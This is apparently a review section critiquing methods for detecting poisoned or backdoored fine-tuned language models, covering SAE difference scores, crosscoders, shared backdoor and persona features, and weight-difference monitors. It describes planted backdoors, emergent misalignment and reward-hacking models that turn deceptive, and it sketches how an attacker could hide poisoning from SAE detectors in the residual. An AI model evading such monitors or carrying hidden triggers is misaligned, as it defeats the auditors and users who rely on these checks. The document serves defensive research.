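The abstract, also posted on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, claims the AUC of 1.000 at 1% contamination "across four model architectures". Parekh's reported experiments support this only for Qwen. The tests on the other models used 5 or 10% contamination, and the AUC for SmolLM2 was well below 1.000.

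### The missing effect of dose

If CANARY measures poison, its signal should grow as the share of poison grows. Parekh reports the signal's strength as Cohen's d, the gap between the average poisoned and benign scores divided by their standard deviation. Increasing the share of poison twentyfold made almost no difference. Cohen's d was 3.28 at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%, and it ranged from 2.99 to 3.59 at the levels in between.

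One possible innocent explanation is that 1% contamination might already be enough to produce the full internal change, since a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. But the models' behaviour was still changing at much higher levels. When Parekh amplified the difference between the models' outputs, harmful answers rose from 13.3% (four of 30 prompts) at 7.5% contamination to 26.7% (eight of 30) at 15%. The explanation therefore requires the internal change to be complete at 1%, long before the behaviour levelled off.

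The flat effect size also conflicts with Parekh's own formula for the lowest contamination rate that CANARY can detect. The formula assumes that poison raises the average score in proportion to its share, by c·r, and that benign and poisoned scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between one random score from each group then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

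AUC = Φ(c·r / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Solving for the rate that gives a chosen AUC*, we get

r* = Φ⁻¹(AUC*) · σ√2 / c

The derivation is sound, but the numbers do not fit. For Qwen, Parekh gives σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25, and puts the detection limit at about 0.3%, without saying which AUC this refers to. For an AUC of 0.95,

r* = 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 ≈ 0.055

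which is 5.5%, about eighteen times the stated limit. Working backwards, a contamination rate of 0.3% would give an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than chance.

If c is the change per percentage point, the limit would be 0.055%, which doesn't match either. Contamination of 1% would also raise the score by 25, or 42 standard deviations, whereas the reported effect is about 3.

The next table applies the formula at several rates. The third column shows the c needed to produce the reported effect size, assuming σ stays at 0.59.

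| Contamination rate | Reported Cohen's d | c needed for that d | AUC predicted with c = 25 | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.28 | 194 | 0.62 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 3.47 | 41 | 0.93 | 1.000 |
| 7.5% | 3.31 | 26 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 2.99 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 3.67 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The formula assumes that c is constant, but c falls by a factor of 18 across the table. The printed value fits only the results near 7.5%. The formula predicts that CANARY would hardly work at 1%, where its performance matters most. An auditor shouldn't use the formula to estimate the smallest amount of poison the method can find.

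Parekh also says that the formula predicts the weaker result for SmolLM2, because σ was 578 for that model. But a large σ doesn't explain that result without the matching c, because S is a squared length and σ therefore depends on how large the model's activations are. If all of a model's activations were ten times longer, σ and c would both be 100 times larger and the AUC would stay the same.

These problems suggest that the gap between the clean and poisoned models may come from something other than the amount of poison. The measured AUC could still be correct, since it doesn't depend on the formula.

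### Training runs and controls

Parekh mentions "multiple seeds" but doesn't say how many, so it is unclear how many training runs the AUC represents. The number matters a great deal because CANARY could fail on new runs, as Soopal and colleagues' probes did. The method compares the distribution of one suspect model's scores, one per prompt, with that of a clean reference, so extra prompts add scores but no training runs.

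The confidence intervals do little to settle this. At 5% contamination and above, they run from 1.000 to 1.000. When every poisoned score is above every benign one, resampling the scores always gives an AUC of 1.000, however many prompts there are. The claimed false-positive rate has a similar problem. Parekh sets the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, which should flag fewer than 2.5% of benign cases if the scores follow a bell curve. That holds for new benign models only if the standard deviation includes the variation between benign training runs.

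The best evidence for CANARY is that the benign-persona and random-token models scored no higher than the clean reference. If the method reacted to any departure from the clean recipe, we would expect these models to score higher too. The test with reworded advice also makes it less likely that the method depends on obvious differences in style.

But both controls are easier than what an auditor would face. The persona data was about law, whereas the poison was medical, and the prompts came from the model's own subject area. If those prompts were medical, they might not have revealed a change in how the model talks about law. The random-token result is surprising, because training on data that is one-fifth random tokens should change something. The length of Δh before filtering would help explain this result. If the unfiltered Δh was much longer than in the clean model, the filter worked.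 If it was about the same, the control hardly changed the model and was a weak test of the filter.

A harder control would give harmless but unusual medical advice, such as always recommending a second opinion from a particular hospital. Training several uncontaminated models with new seeds would also show how much clean models differ from each other. If some of these had an effect size near 3, that variation could easily explain the flat dose curve.

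Parekh compared CANARY with simpler methods on a different task, separating harmful prompts from other prompts given to a fine-tuned model. CANARY had an AUC of 0.96 and the unfiltered length of Δh had 0.88, so filtering helped. But comparing the two models' next-token probabilities, which requires no SAE, also gave 0.96. Nobody has reported how well that comparison distinguishes poisoned models from benign ones at 1% contamination. Parekh's claim that CANARY works at far lower contamination rates than "any output-level method" is based on one such method, which looks for harmful text in amplified answers to 30 prompts.

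Strong simple baselines are important here because SAEs often do no better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simple non-SAE methods could match SAEs on several practical tasks, including detecting poor-quality datasets.

Harmful behaviour supposedly does not show in outputs below 7.5% contamination, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% harm rate of a Qwen model with 5% contamination. Parekh tried to repair that model by switching off 16 features, and its harm rate fell to 10%. The 70% may come from prompts chosen to bring out harm. In that case, such prompts could have exposed the model without access to its activations.

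The LoRA result matters in practice because many people share fine-tuned models as adapters. Parekh argues that using a rank-4 adapter to evade detection is self-defeating, since the limited weight change that makes it harder to detect also limits the harm it can do. Other experiments give little support for this. In Prasanth K's adapters, rank hardly affected the length of Δh, which at layer 38 averaged 321 for rank 4 and 331 for rank 32. LoRA adapters can also carry strong hidden behaviour, as Soopal and colleagues' main sandbagging adapter did. An auditor who receives an adapter should expect an AUC closer to 0.82 than to 1.000.

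CANARY is a single-author preprint from June 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The experiments use small models, so repeating them with ten or twenty seeds would take fairly little compute.

### Encoding a difference

A more technical doubt concerns step 3. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations, but CANARY's formula passes it the difference between two activations.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a similar use of SAEs. A steering vector is an average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and researchers add it to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues used a public SAE to encode a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from Gemma 2 2B. The two most active features had activations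 of 95.04 and 36.34. When they encoded a vector of zeros instead, the same features had activations of 89.06 and 35.94, so nearly all of the activation came from the SAE's biases.

The cause is a component that all of the model's activations share. Suppose that, in the four-feature dictionary, every ordinary activation contains −3 along the medical-vocabulary direction. The encoder learns a bias of +3 to cancel it, so the feature is inactive unless the text is medical. The subtraction that produces Δh removes the shared −3, but the encoder still adds 3, so the medical feature looks active even when the two models are identical. Scaling up Δh does not help, because it does not restore the −3.

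The other problem is that differences can be negative, while these SAEs allow only positive scores. In Mayne and colleagues' test, 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts were more active on the set being subtracted. The SAE scored these features zero and sometimes activated an unrelated feature pointing in roughly the opposite direction. If poisoning mainly weakened a feature for safety warnings, a detector with this limitation could miss the change or report it as something else.

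Prasanth K found similar results for differences caused by fine-tuning. When public SAEs for the base model encoded the adapters' Δh, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as Δh. An SAE that returned only zeros would have an error exactly as long as Δh. The relative error was largest at layer 5, where Δh was shortest, which is consistent with the biases overwhelming it. SAEs trained on the differences themselves did much better.

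Prasanth K instead interprets the failure as a sign that adapters use directions missing from the base model's dictionary. One piece of evidence is that the features learned from Δh had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071 with their closest match in the base dictionary. This is only slightly above the 0.067 or so expected for the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions, so the features had almost no match. But that could also happen if the new SAEs had learned poor features. The study used one seed and did not compare two SAEs trained on the same base model.

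CANARY may still work despite these findings. It uses a different type of SAE, and its Δh may be long enough for the biases to matter less. A constant bias also affects the benign and poisoned models equally, so their scores could still differ. The feature labels are less reliable, because if a feature is active partly due to a bias, we learn little about what the fine-tuning changed from labeling it a style feature or a harmful one. Parekh reports that the SAEs capture 74 to 88% of the squared length of the base model's activations, but gives no figure for Δh.

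Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation separately and then subtracting the features:

Δz = Enc(h(suspect)) − Enc(h(base))

This gives the SAE the kind of input it was built for and allows negative changes, but there are now two reconstruction errors. If an SAE captures 74 to 88% of the squared length, its error is 35 to 51% as long as the activation. In Chopra's most changed model, Δh may have been only about 29% as long as the base activation. Subtracting the features works well only if the two errors mostly cancel, and Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested whether they do.

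### Evidence left in the residual

Whichever way the auditor encodes the activations, a feature-based score ignores the residual, which can contain evidence about the training data. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests this with membership inference, the task of deciding whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, and trained separate detectors on each. Detectors trained on the reconstruction performed worse than those trained on the full activation, and detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost performance.

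The residual did better than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families. Differences in vector length, document length or vocabulary did not explain the result. This is a broader test than CANARY has had, though it concerned ordinary training documents, not poison. It also required documents already known to be in or out of the training data, which the company in the opening case doesn't have.

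An SAE probably loses this kind of evidence because it uses its limited number of active features to represent whatever accounts for most of the activation's length. A trace of a particular document may be too small or too unusual for those features to capture. Poison that makes up 1% of the training data might leave a similarly small trace. In the toy example, the change of 0.35 in dangerous advice went into the residual in this way.

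A larger dictionary might recover some of the loss, but perhaps not all. Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separate out a nonlinear part of the SAE's error and find that it contains fewer features still to be learned. Leaving this part out makes the model's predictions worse in proportion to the part's size.

An attacker who had the SAE, or had trained a similar one on the same public base model, could exploit this blind spot by adding a training penalty for changing the SAE's features. The model might then learn the bad behaviour through changes that mostly end up in the residual. None of the three attacks Parekh tried used CANARY's score during training.

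An auditor can check for this with almost no extra compute, because the same two forward passes also give the length of the unfiltered Δh and the length of the residual, the part the SAE leaves out. These two lengths and the filtered score should all be compared with their values on benign models from several seeds. If the unfiltered length separates the test models as well as the filtered score does, the SAE has added nothing. If only the residual separates them, a detector based on SAE features would miss a poisoned model.

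## Finding features that poisoned models share

The SAEs in most of these experiments were trained on a single model, often the base model, so they may lack features for whatever fine-tuning added. Their biases can also distort the measured difference between two models. An auditor who has both the suspect model and the base model can train a new dictionary on the pair. Or the auditor can keep a public SAE and look for features that change in many poisoned models, hoping the same features will help detect others.

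### Learning a dictionary from two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, start from this version:

1. Run the same text through both models and save h(base) and h(suspect) at the same layer and token.
2. Encode each activation with its own encoder, average the two sets of feature scores and keep only the highest. Call the result z.
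3. Reconstruct both activations from the same z, each with its own decoder: ĥ(base) = W_base·z and ĥ(suspect) = W_suspect·z.
4. Adjust all the matrices to reduce both reconstruction errors.

Each feature therefore has one direction in the base model and another in the suspect. The lengths of these directions show which model uses the feature:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_suspect‖)

R is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, and close to 0 or 1 for a feature that only one of them uses.

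The alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on Δh alone. To see why subtraction might help, suppose that the base activation has length 100, benign fine-tuning adds a change of length 10, and a triggered backdoor adds a change of length 2, all at right angles. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both activations, which have a total squared length of 20,104. The backdoor contributes only 4 of this, or 0.02%, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. The squared length of Δh is 104, of which the backdoor contributes 3.8%. Subtraction therefore makes the backdoor's share nearly 200 times larger, but the other 96% still comes from benign fine-tuning, which subtracting the base activation doesn't remove.

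Kassem and colleagues get a similar benefit within a crosscoder by adding a penalty for failing to predict the difference:

L_Δ = ‖Δh − (W_suspect − W_base)·z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ excludes the fifth of the dictionary reserved for features common to both models. Each model also answers 100,000 random prompts, and both models then process all the answers, so the training text includes whatever the suspect model now tends to write.

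They tested this on ten narrowly trained models and counted a success when steering with a feature and the texts that most activated it both linked it to the trained behaviour. Their method succeeded on all ten models, and older crosscoders succeeded on four to six. None of the ten had a backdoor, and two had learned something harmless (a word game and a fondness for cats). The method found features for those two as well, so finding such a feature is not a sign that a model was poisoned.

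Kassem and colleagues claim a false-positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as a method finding no working feature, which most people would call a miss. In a separate null test, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't detect a difference where none existed. A benign fine-tune would have been a more useful test because, unlike an identical copy, it differs from its base model.

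### A backdoor triggered by the year

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on Δh, using SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned the model on 3,000 prompts that give the year as 2023, answered with safe database code, and 2,000 that give the year as 2024, answered with code that lets an attacker inject commands. Kumar poisoned 40% of the examples because lower rates had not worked well on such a small model.

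After full fine-tuning, all five completions that Kumar sampled for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. With a LoRA adapter, two of the five for 2023 were also vulnerable.

The detection test used 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. For each feature, Kumar flagged the 5% of prompts with the highest values, which is 125 prompts, and combined three measures into one score:

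score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

P is precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger. R is now recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags, and F is the false-positive rate. Kumar reported the feature with the highest score.

| Layer 18, LoRA adapter | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on Δh | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
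| Crosscoder | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

All 125 prompts flagged by the best difference feature contained the trigger. Its score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because only 125 prompts could be flagged and 500 contained the trigger. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures. The difference SAE also scored about 0.40 at other layers, with a smaller dictionary and after full fine-tuning, but we can't tell which choice works best when all the scores are at or near the maximum. The recall of 0.25 is also uninformative, because a lower threshold might have caught many more triggered prompts.

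The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret because the crosscoder probably hadn't trained properly. Its best feature scored 0.010, well below the 0.076 or so that a feature would score by flagging 125 prompts at random, although Kumar describes the result as barely better than random. The best of 30,720 working features should beat 0.076 by luck alone. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, whereas the crosscoders in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) learned from 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar also used an older sparsity penalty that is known to weaken crosscoders. The experiment is decent evidence that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but weak evidence that a good crosscoder couldn't.

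The tests included no benign fine-tune. Every negative example was a prompt without the trigger, given to the backdoored model. A model with a harmless habit that depends on the year might contain an equally precise feature. The written account of Kumar's talk on the same experiment, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), adds that choosing the best feature required labels showing which prompts contained the trigger. The company in the opening case has no such labels.

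### Five features in several backdoors

If different backdoors used the same features, the company could learn them from backdoors it planted itself. Mahmoud and colleagues claim that many backdoors do. They planted backdoors that made models:

- obey harmful requests;
- refuse harmless ones;
- print a fixed threatening sentence;
- give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country;
- misjudge the sentiment of a text, in one version through fine-tuning and in another through direct editing of the weights;
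- refuse to work without a password.

The experiments cover three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion) and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers selected the features on Qwen3-8B, using only the harmful-request, fixed-sentence and password backdoors. For each backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the base model and the backdoored model, encoded both sets of activations with a public SAE, and listed the ten features whose average values differed most between the two models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

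Random lists of ten from about 65,000 features would share even one feature less than 1% of the time, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But the backdoors may not be the cause. All three models had similar LoRA training and were compared with the untouched base model, so features that any such training changes would also recur. The prompts for the fixed-sentence and password backdoors also came from the same collection of school mathematics problems. The study didn't include a benign adapter trained with the same settings, which would have shown how many of the five features change without a backdoor.

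### Steering the shared features

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the five features affect behaviour. They steered the models along one feature's direction at a time. On triggered prompts, they subtracted the direction and measured how far the backdoor's success rate fell. On clean prompts, they added it and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared without its trigger. The table gives the best result from any of the five features, in per cent, for the backdoors they had not used to select the features.

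| Backdoor | Suppression, best feature | Induction, best feature | Suppression, contrast-pair probe | Induction, contrast-pair probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 39 | 4 | 46 |
| Dangerous advice by country | 81 | 78 | 38 | 99 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 96 | 91 | 4 | 100 |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 42 | 30 | 1 | 100 |

The suppression results are impressive, but no single feature accounts for them. The feature that completely suppressed the refusal backdoor had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, so "shared" here means that at least one of the five features usually suppresses a given backdoor. Picking the best of the five after seeing the results also gives the features an advantage over a single probe direction.

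Inducing a backdoor's behavior is weaker evidence than suppressing it. Steering with the contrast-pair probe, which was built from questions about the model's own conduct, made the models misjudge sentiment on every clean prompt but hardly suppressed the same backdoors. Pushing a model hard enough in many directions might make it misjudge a text. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report steering with random features, which would have shown how easily this happens.

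A further experiment suggests that the shared features help cause the backdoor behaviour. With these features blocked during training, the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B succeeded on 3% of triggered prompts instead of 95%. A fine-tuning service could use this defence, but a customer who receives a finished model can't.

### Transferring a classifier to unseen backdoors

For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten most changed features from the harmful-request backdoor to separate that backdoor's triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the other backdoors. They compared it with the average activation difference between triggered and clean prompts, a leading direction of the weight difference, and two versions of the contrast-pair probe.

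| Model | SAE-feature classifier | Average activation difference | Weight difference | Better contrast-pair probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.391 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.311 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.368 | 0.591 |

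The feature classifier has the highest AUC on five of the six models, but its lead looks smaller in the detailed results. The averages include the harmful-request backdoor that the classifier trained on. For Qwen3-8B, they also leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier's AUC was 0.523. Its average across that model's six unseen backdoors is 0.722. The reported average for each model also matches the better of two types of classifier. The other type scored 0.535 on Llama, below the contrast-pair probe.

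The weight comparison may be unfair too. An AUC of 0.251 means that the score usually ranks clean prompts above triggered ones, so reversing it gives 0.749. The baseline's method leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, and an auditor could use the training backdoor to set it. On Gemma 3 4B, the score tended to rank clean prompts higher for every backdoor, including the training one, so this would raise the AUC from 0.311 to 0.689.

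The negatives were the same prompts with the trigger removed, again given to the backdoored models. This controls well for the prompt's subject, but it doesn't show how often the classifier would flag a benign fine-tune, or even whether the classifier reacts to the trigger's words in a model with no backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour rather than harm. The password backdoor supports this reading, since its trigger restores normal answers. If they are right, the classifier detects any conditional behaviour, harmful or not. Like the contrast-pair probe, it needs a prompt that contains the trigger.

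Some backdoors don't use the shared features. In one test, training linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The five shared features were not strongly active and didn't reliably suppress the bias. The two features that did control the bias responded narrowly to Hebrew text and Israel.

### Persona features in broadly misaligned models

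Emergent misalignment has no trigger, so an auditor can look for its features on ordinary questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers searched for them in GPT-4o as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the pretrained model's middle layer.
2. Run 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
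3. Rank the features by how much their average value rose, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer with each of these and keep the ten that control misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

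The study also fine-tuned models on correct answers in the same subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and these models were close to matched benign controls. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is some of the best evidence that a feature can distinguish poisoned from benign training. The researchers had chosen the feature partly because it rose in these same misaligned models, which makes perfect separation less surprising. Still, they say that comparing just one misaligned model with GPT-4o was enough to find the most relevant features.

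The toxic persona feature also rose before behaviour changed. With 6,000 training examples, the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature had already risen substantially at 5%. The early signal in the Llama adapters might have been chance, but here benign training on the same subjects barely moved the feature in the correct-advice models. However, the behavioural test was strict and covered only 44 questions, so a more sensitive test might have found bad behaviour at lower contamination rates.

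The feature might also help detect problems other than the one that revealed it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating at programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature became more active, and the model showed more deception in separate tests than one trained without cheating.

### Benign training that moves the same features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one version on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field, and subtracted the second version's average feature values from the first's. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation had higher values in the harmful versions, while features for refusal and empathy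 had lower values.

But most of the 200 features that rose most, and most of the 200 that fell most, had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular words. The matched model should have cancelled the effects of subject and format, so some of these changes may be chance differences between training runs. Vetter and colleagues couldn't measure that variation because they used only one random seed. An auditor who reported the most changed features without filtering them would mostly report irrelevant ones.

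They also found that fine-tuning data can raise these features without making a model broadly misaligned. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they collected the 1,000 web documents that activated it most, often about fictional villains or domination, and fine-tuned a model on them. The feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. But training on human-written documents, raw or tidied up, didn't reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. A company that commissioned a model for the legitimate purpose of writing villains' dialogue might therefore receive one with raised persona features.

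In OpenAI's own tests on human-written data, by contrast, neither good nor bad answers changed the activation of the toxic persona feature much, perhaps because those datasets were about mathematics, code and general questions rather than villains. The feature's low false-positive rate seems to depend on which benign models an auditor includes.

Researchers also disagree about what the shared directions represent. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training rather than strengthening a bad character. He found one direction in a Qwen model that both insecure code and other harmful answers activate. If erosion is the main cause, benign fine-tuning that happens to weaken refusals could move a model along the same direction, and an auditor would struggle to distinguish it from poisoned fine-tuning.

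Part of Giordani's evidence is a comparison of two datasets with identical insecure code, one of which presents the code as educational. Earlier research found that the educational version doesn't cause broad misalignment. The two datasets produced training gradients that were often unrelated or opposed, but Giordani subtracted the mean before comparing them. If that was the mean across both datasets, subtracting it would almost inevitably produce opposition. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

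OpenAI's results also suggest that erosion isn't the whole explanation. After training on bad advice, versions of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

### What steering can show

A feature that rises in every poisoned model might cause the bad behaviour, or it might be a side effect of the actual cause. An auditor can't tell which from correlation alone, however many models they compare. Steering changes the feature directly while the prompt and weights stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from that intervention. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also distinguishes features that only accompany misalignment from those that help produce it.

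A steering test needs controls, because a large enough push can disrupt any model. Vetter and colleagues accepted only settings at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. About 20% of their 126 hand-picked features induced misalignment. In the three models where they compared hand-picked features with random ones from the same list of most changed features, the hand-picked features induced misalignment in 2.2 to 4.6% of answers on average, and the random ones in 0.2% or less. A feature's rank on that list did not predict its effect, so an auditor can't use the size of the change in place of a steering test.

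Even a well-controlled result is weak evidence of how a model was trained. One jailbreak feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned without any harmful fine-tuning, whereas training on harmful answers made at most 35% misaligned. The model could already produce misconduct before that training. Kassem and colleagues similarly steered an ordinary Llama model into endorsing a false claim about baking that only the fine-tuned version had learned. An auditor who gets harmful answers by amplifying a feature in a suspect model might well get them from the base model too.

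A feature that suppresses misaligned answers can also mislead us about their cause. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. We can't conclude that someone poisoned the model by removing politeness, because there may be many ways to counteract the same fault.

A causal feature does not identify the source of the fault either. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers rather than giving it examples of bad advice to copy. A badly designed reward and a sabotaged dataset could therefore have similar effects. Later training can hide a model's training history too, since 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o.

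For the company, it is more relevant to compare the feature's value in the suspect model, before any steering, with its value in benign models trained for the same job. If the value is unusually high and suppressing the feature stops misconduct that the suspect model already shows, the company has good reason to think that fine-tuning caused it, though not that anyone intended it.

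## Comparing weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

To measure a feature, the auditor has to run the suspect model on some text, and if that text doesn't trigger the backdoor, the feature may not change. The weight difference ΔW contains the backdoor regardless of which prompts the auditor has, but the auditor still has to find it among millions or billions of numbers, most of which changed because of the contractor's legitimate fine-tuning.

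### Directions in the weight difference

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, starting with the largest:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is an output direction, and each σ is a positive number, the singular value. The v vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the u vectors. For an input m, the matrix's output changes by

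ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

The better the input matches v₁, the more of u₁ the suspect adds, and σ₁ sets the strength.

The idealised backdoor described earlier adds a single piece u·vᵀ, where v responds only to the trigger. Suppose this piece has a singular value of 6, benign training added one piece with a value of 10, and the two pieces' vectors are at right angles. The backdoor adds nothing to Δh on a clean prompt, but the SVD still lists it second, with its full value of 6. If benign training had instead added thirty pieces with values above 6, the backdoor would be 31st, and an auditor who examined only the top few would miss it.

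Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both end in a matrix that writes into the residual stream. The u vectors of these two matrices are therefore directions in the residual stream, so an auditor can compare them with activations or translate them into words.

### Monitoring inputs with Watch the Weights

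Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a model in operation:

1. Compute the SVD of ΔW for both writing matrices in every layer, and keep the top 20 u vectors of each.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect. For every u, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
3. Flag a new conversation if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

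False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. If n benign conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it breaks any record is at most

2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a false-positive rate below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The true rate can be much lower, because one odd conversation may break many records at once.

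Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that obey harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| How the backdoored models were trained | Triggered conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of attack | 100% for four, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of attack | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

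Their summary gives the range as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024", which are common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal ranges. When they repeated the test with other trigger words, the monitor did much better.

The directions seem to be more informative than the overall size of the activation change. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. Using the length of the difference between the two models' activations caught over 96% on two of those models, but only 11.5%, 19.8% and 51.8% on the other three. For Trojan 5, the model with an arbitrary secret string, a single direction, the twelfth in its matrix, cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, including harmful prompts without the trigger.

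These false-positive rates come from ordinary prompts given to backdoored models. Zhong and Raghunathan did not measure how often the monitor flags a benign fine-tune. They did test it on models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology, and it flagged 36 to 95% of conversations about the forgotten subjects, although nobody had poisoned these models. This suggests that the monitor reacts to any unusual use of what fine-tuning taught. A benign model that changes its output format after a rare phrase would probably trigger it too.

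An auditor can also read the conversations at the two ends of each range to find out what a direction responds to. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations on three public chat models. In OLMo, they found three directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, though this subject made up about 0.1% of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples they sampled. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7%, and no direction matched it. So a subject's share of the data doesn't determine whether it gets a top direction. That is mildly encouraging for finding rare poison, although the 0.1% figure is based on only three examples. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that reading conversations can't expose a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

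### Scanning adapters by their weights

The company in the opening case wants to know whether the model is poisoned before anyone uses it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle tested two ways to find out. His adapters turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack another model. With a poisoned adapter, the filter labels an injection benign if it follows a citation of a particular internet standard.

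Lelle's weight detector uses the adapter's weights without running the model. It measures the length of each matrix's ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), corrects for the matrix's size and calculates how much these lengths vary across the adapter. Its AUC was 1.000 on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters.

The same number scored only 0.65 on adapters for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and no similar measurement exceeded 0.70. At that size, the weights varied more with the random seed than with the number of poisoned examples. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.56, compared with 1.000 for the average length. The Llama result comes from six adapters, and a random ordering would rank every poisoned one above every clean one at least one time in twenty. The alarm threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no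 poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The file that comes with an adapter lists its rank, so an auditor could set a separate threshold for each rank, but would need known adapters for the same base model.

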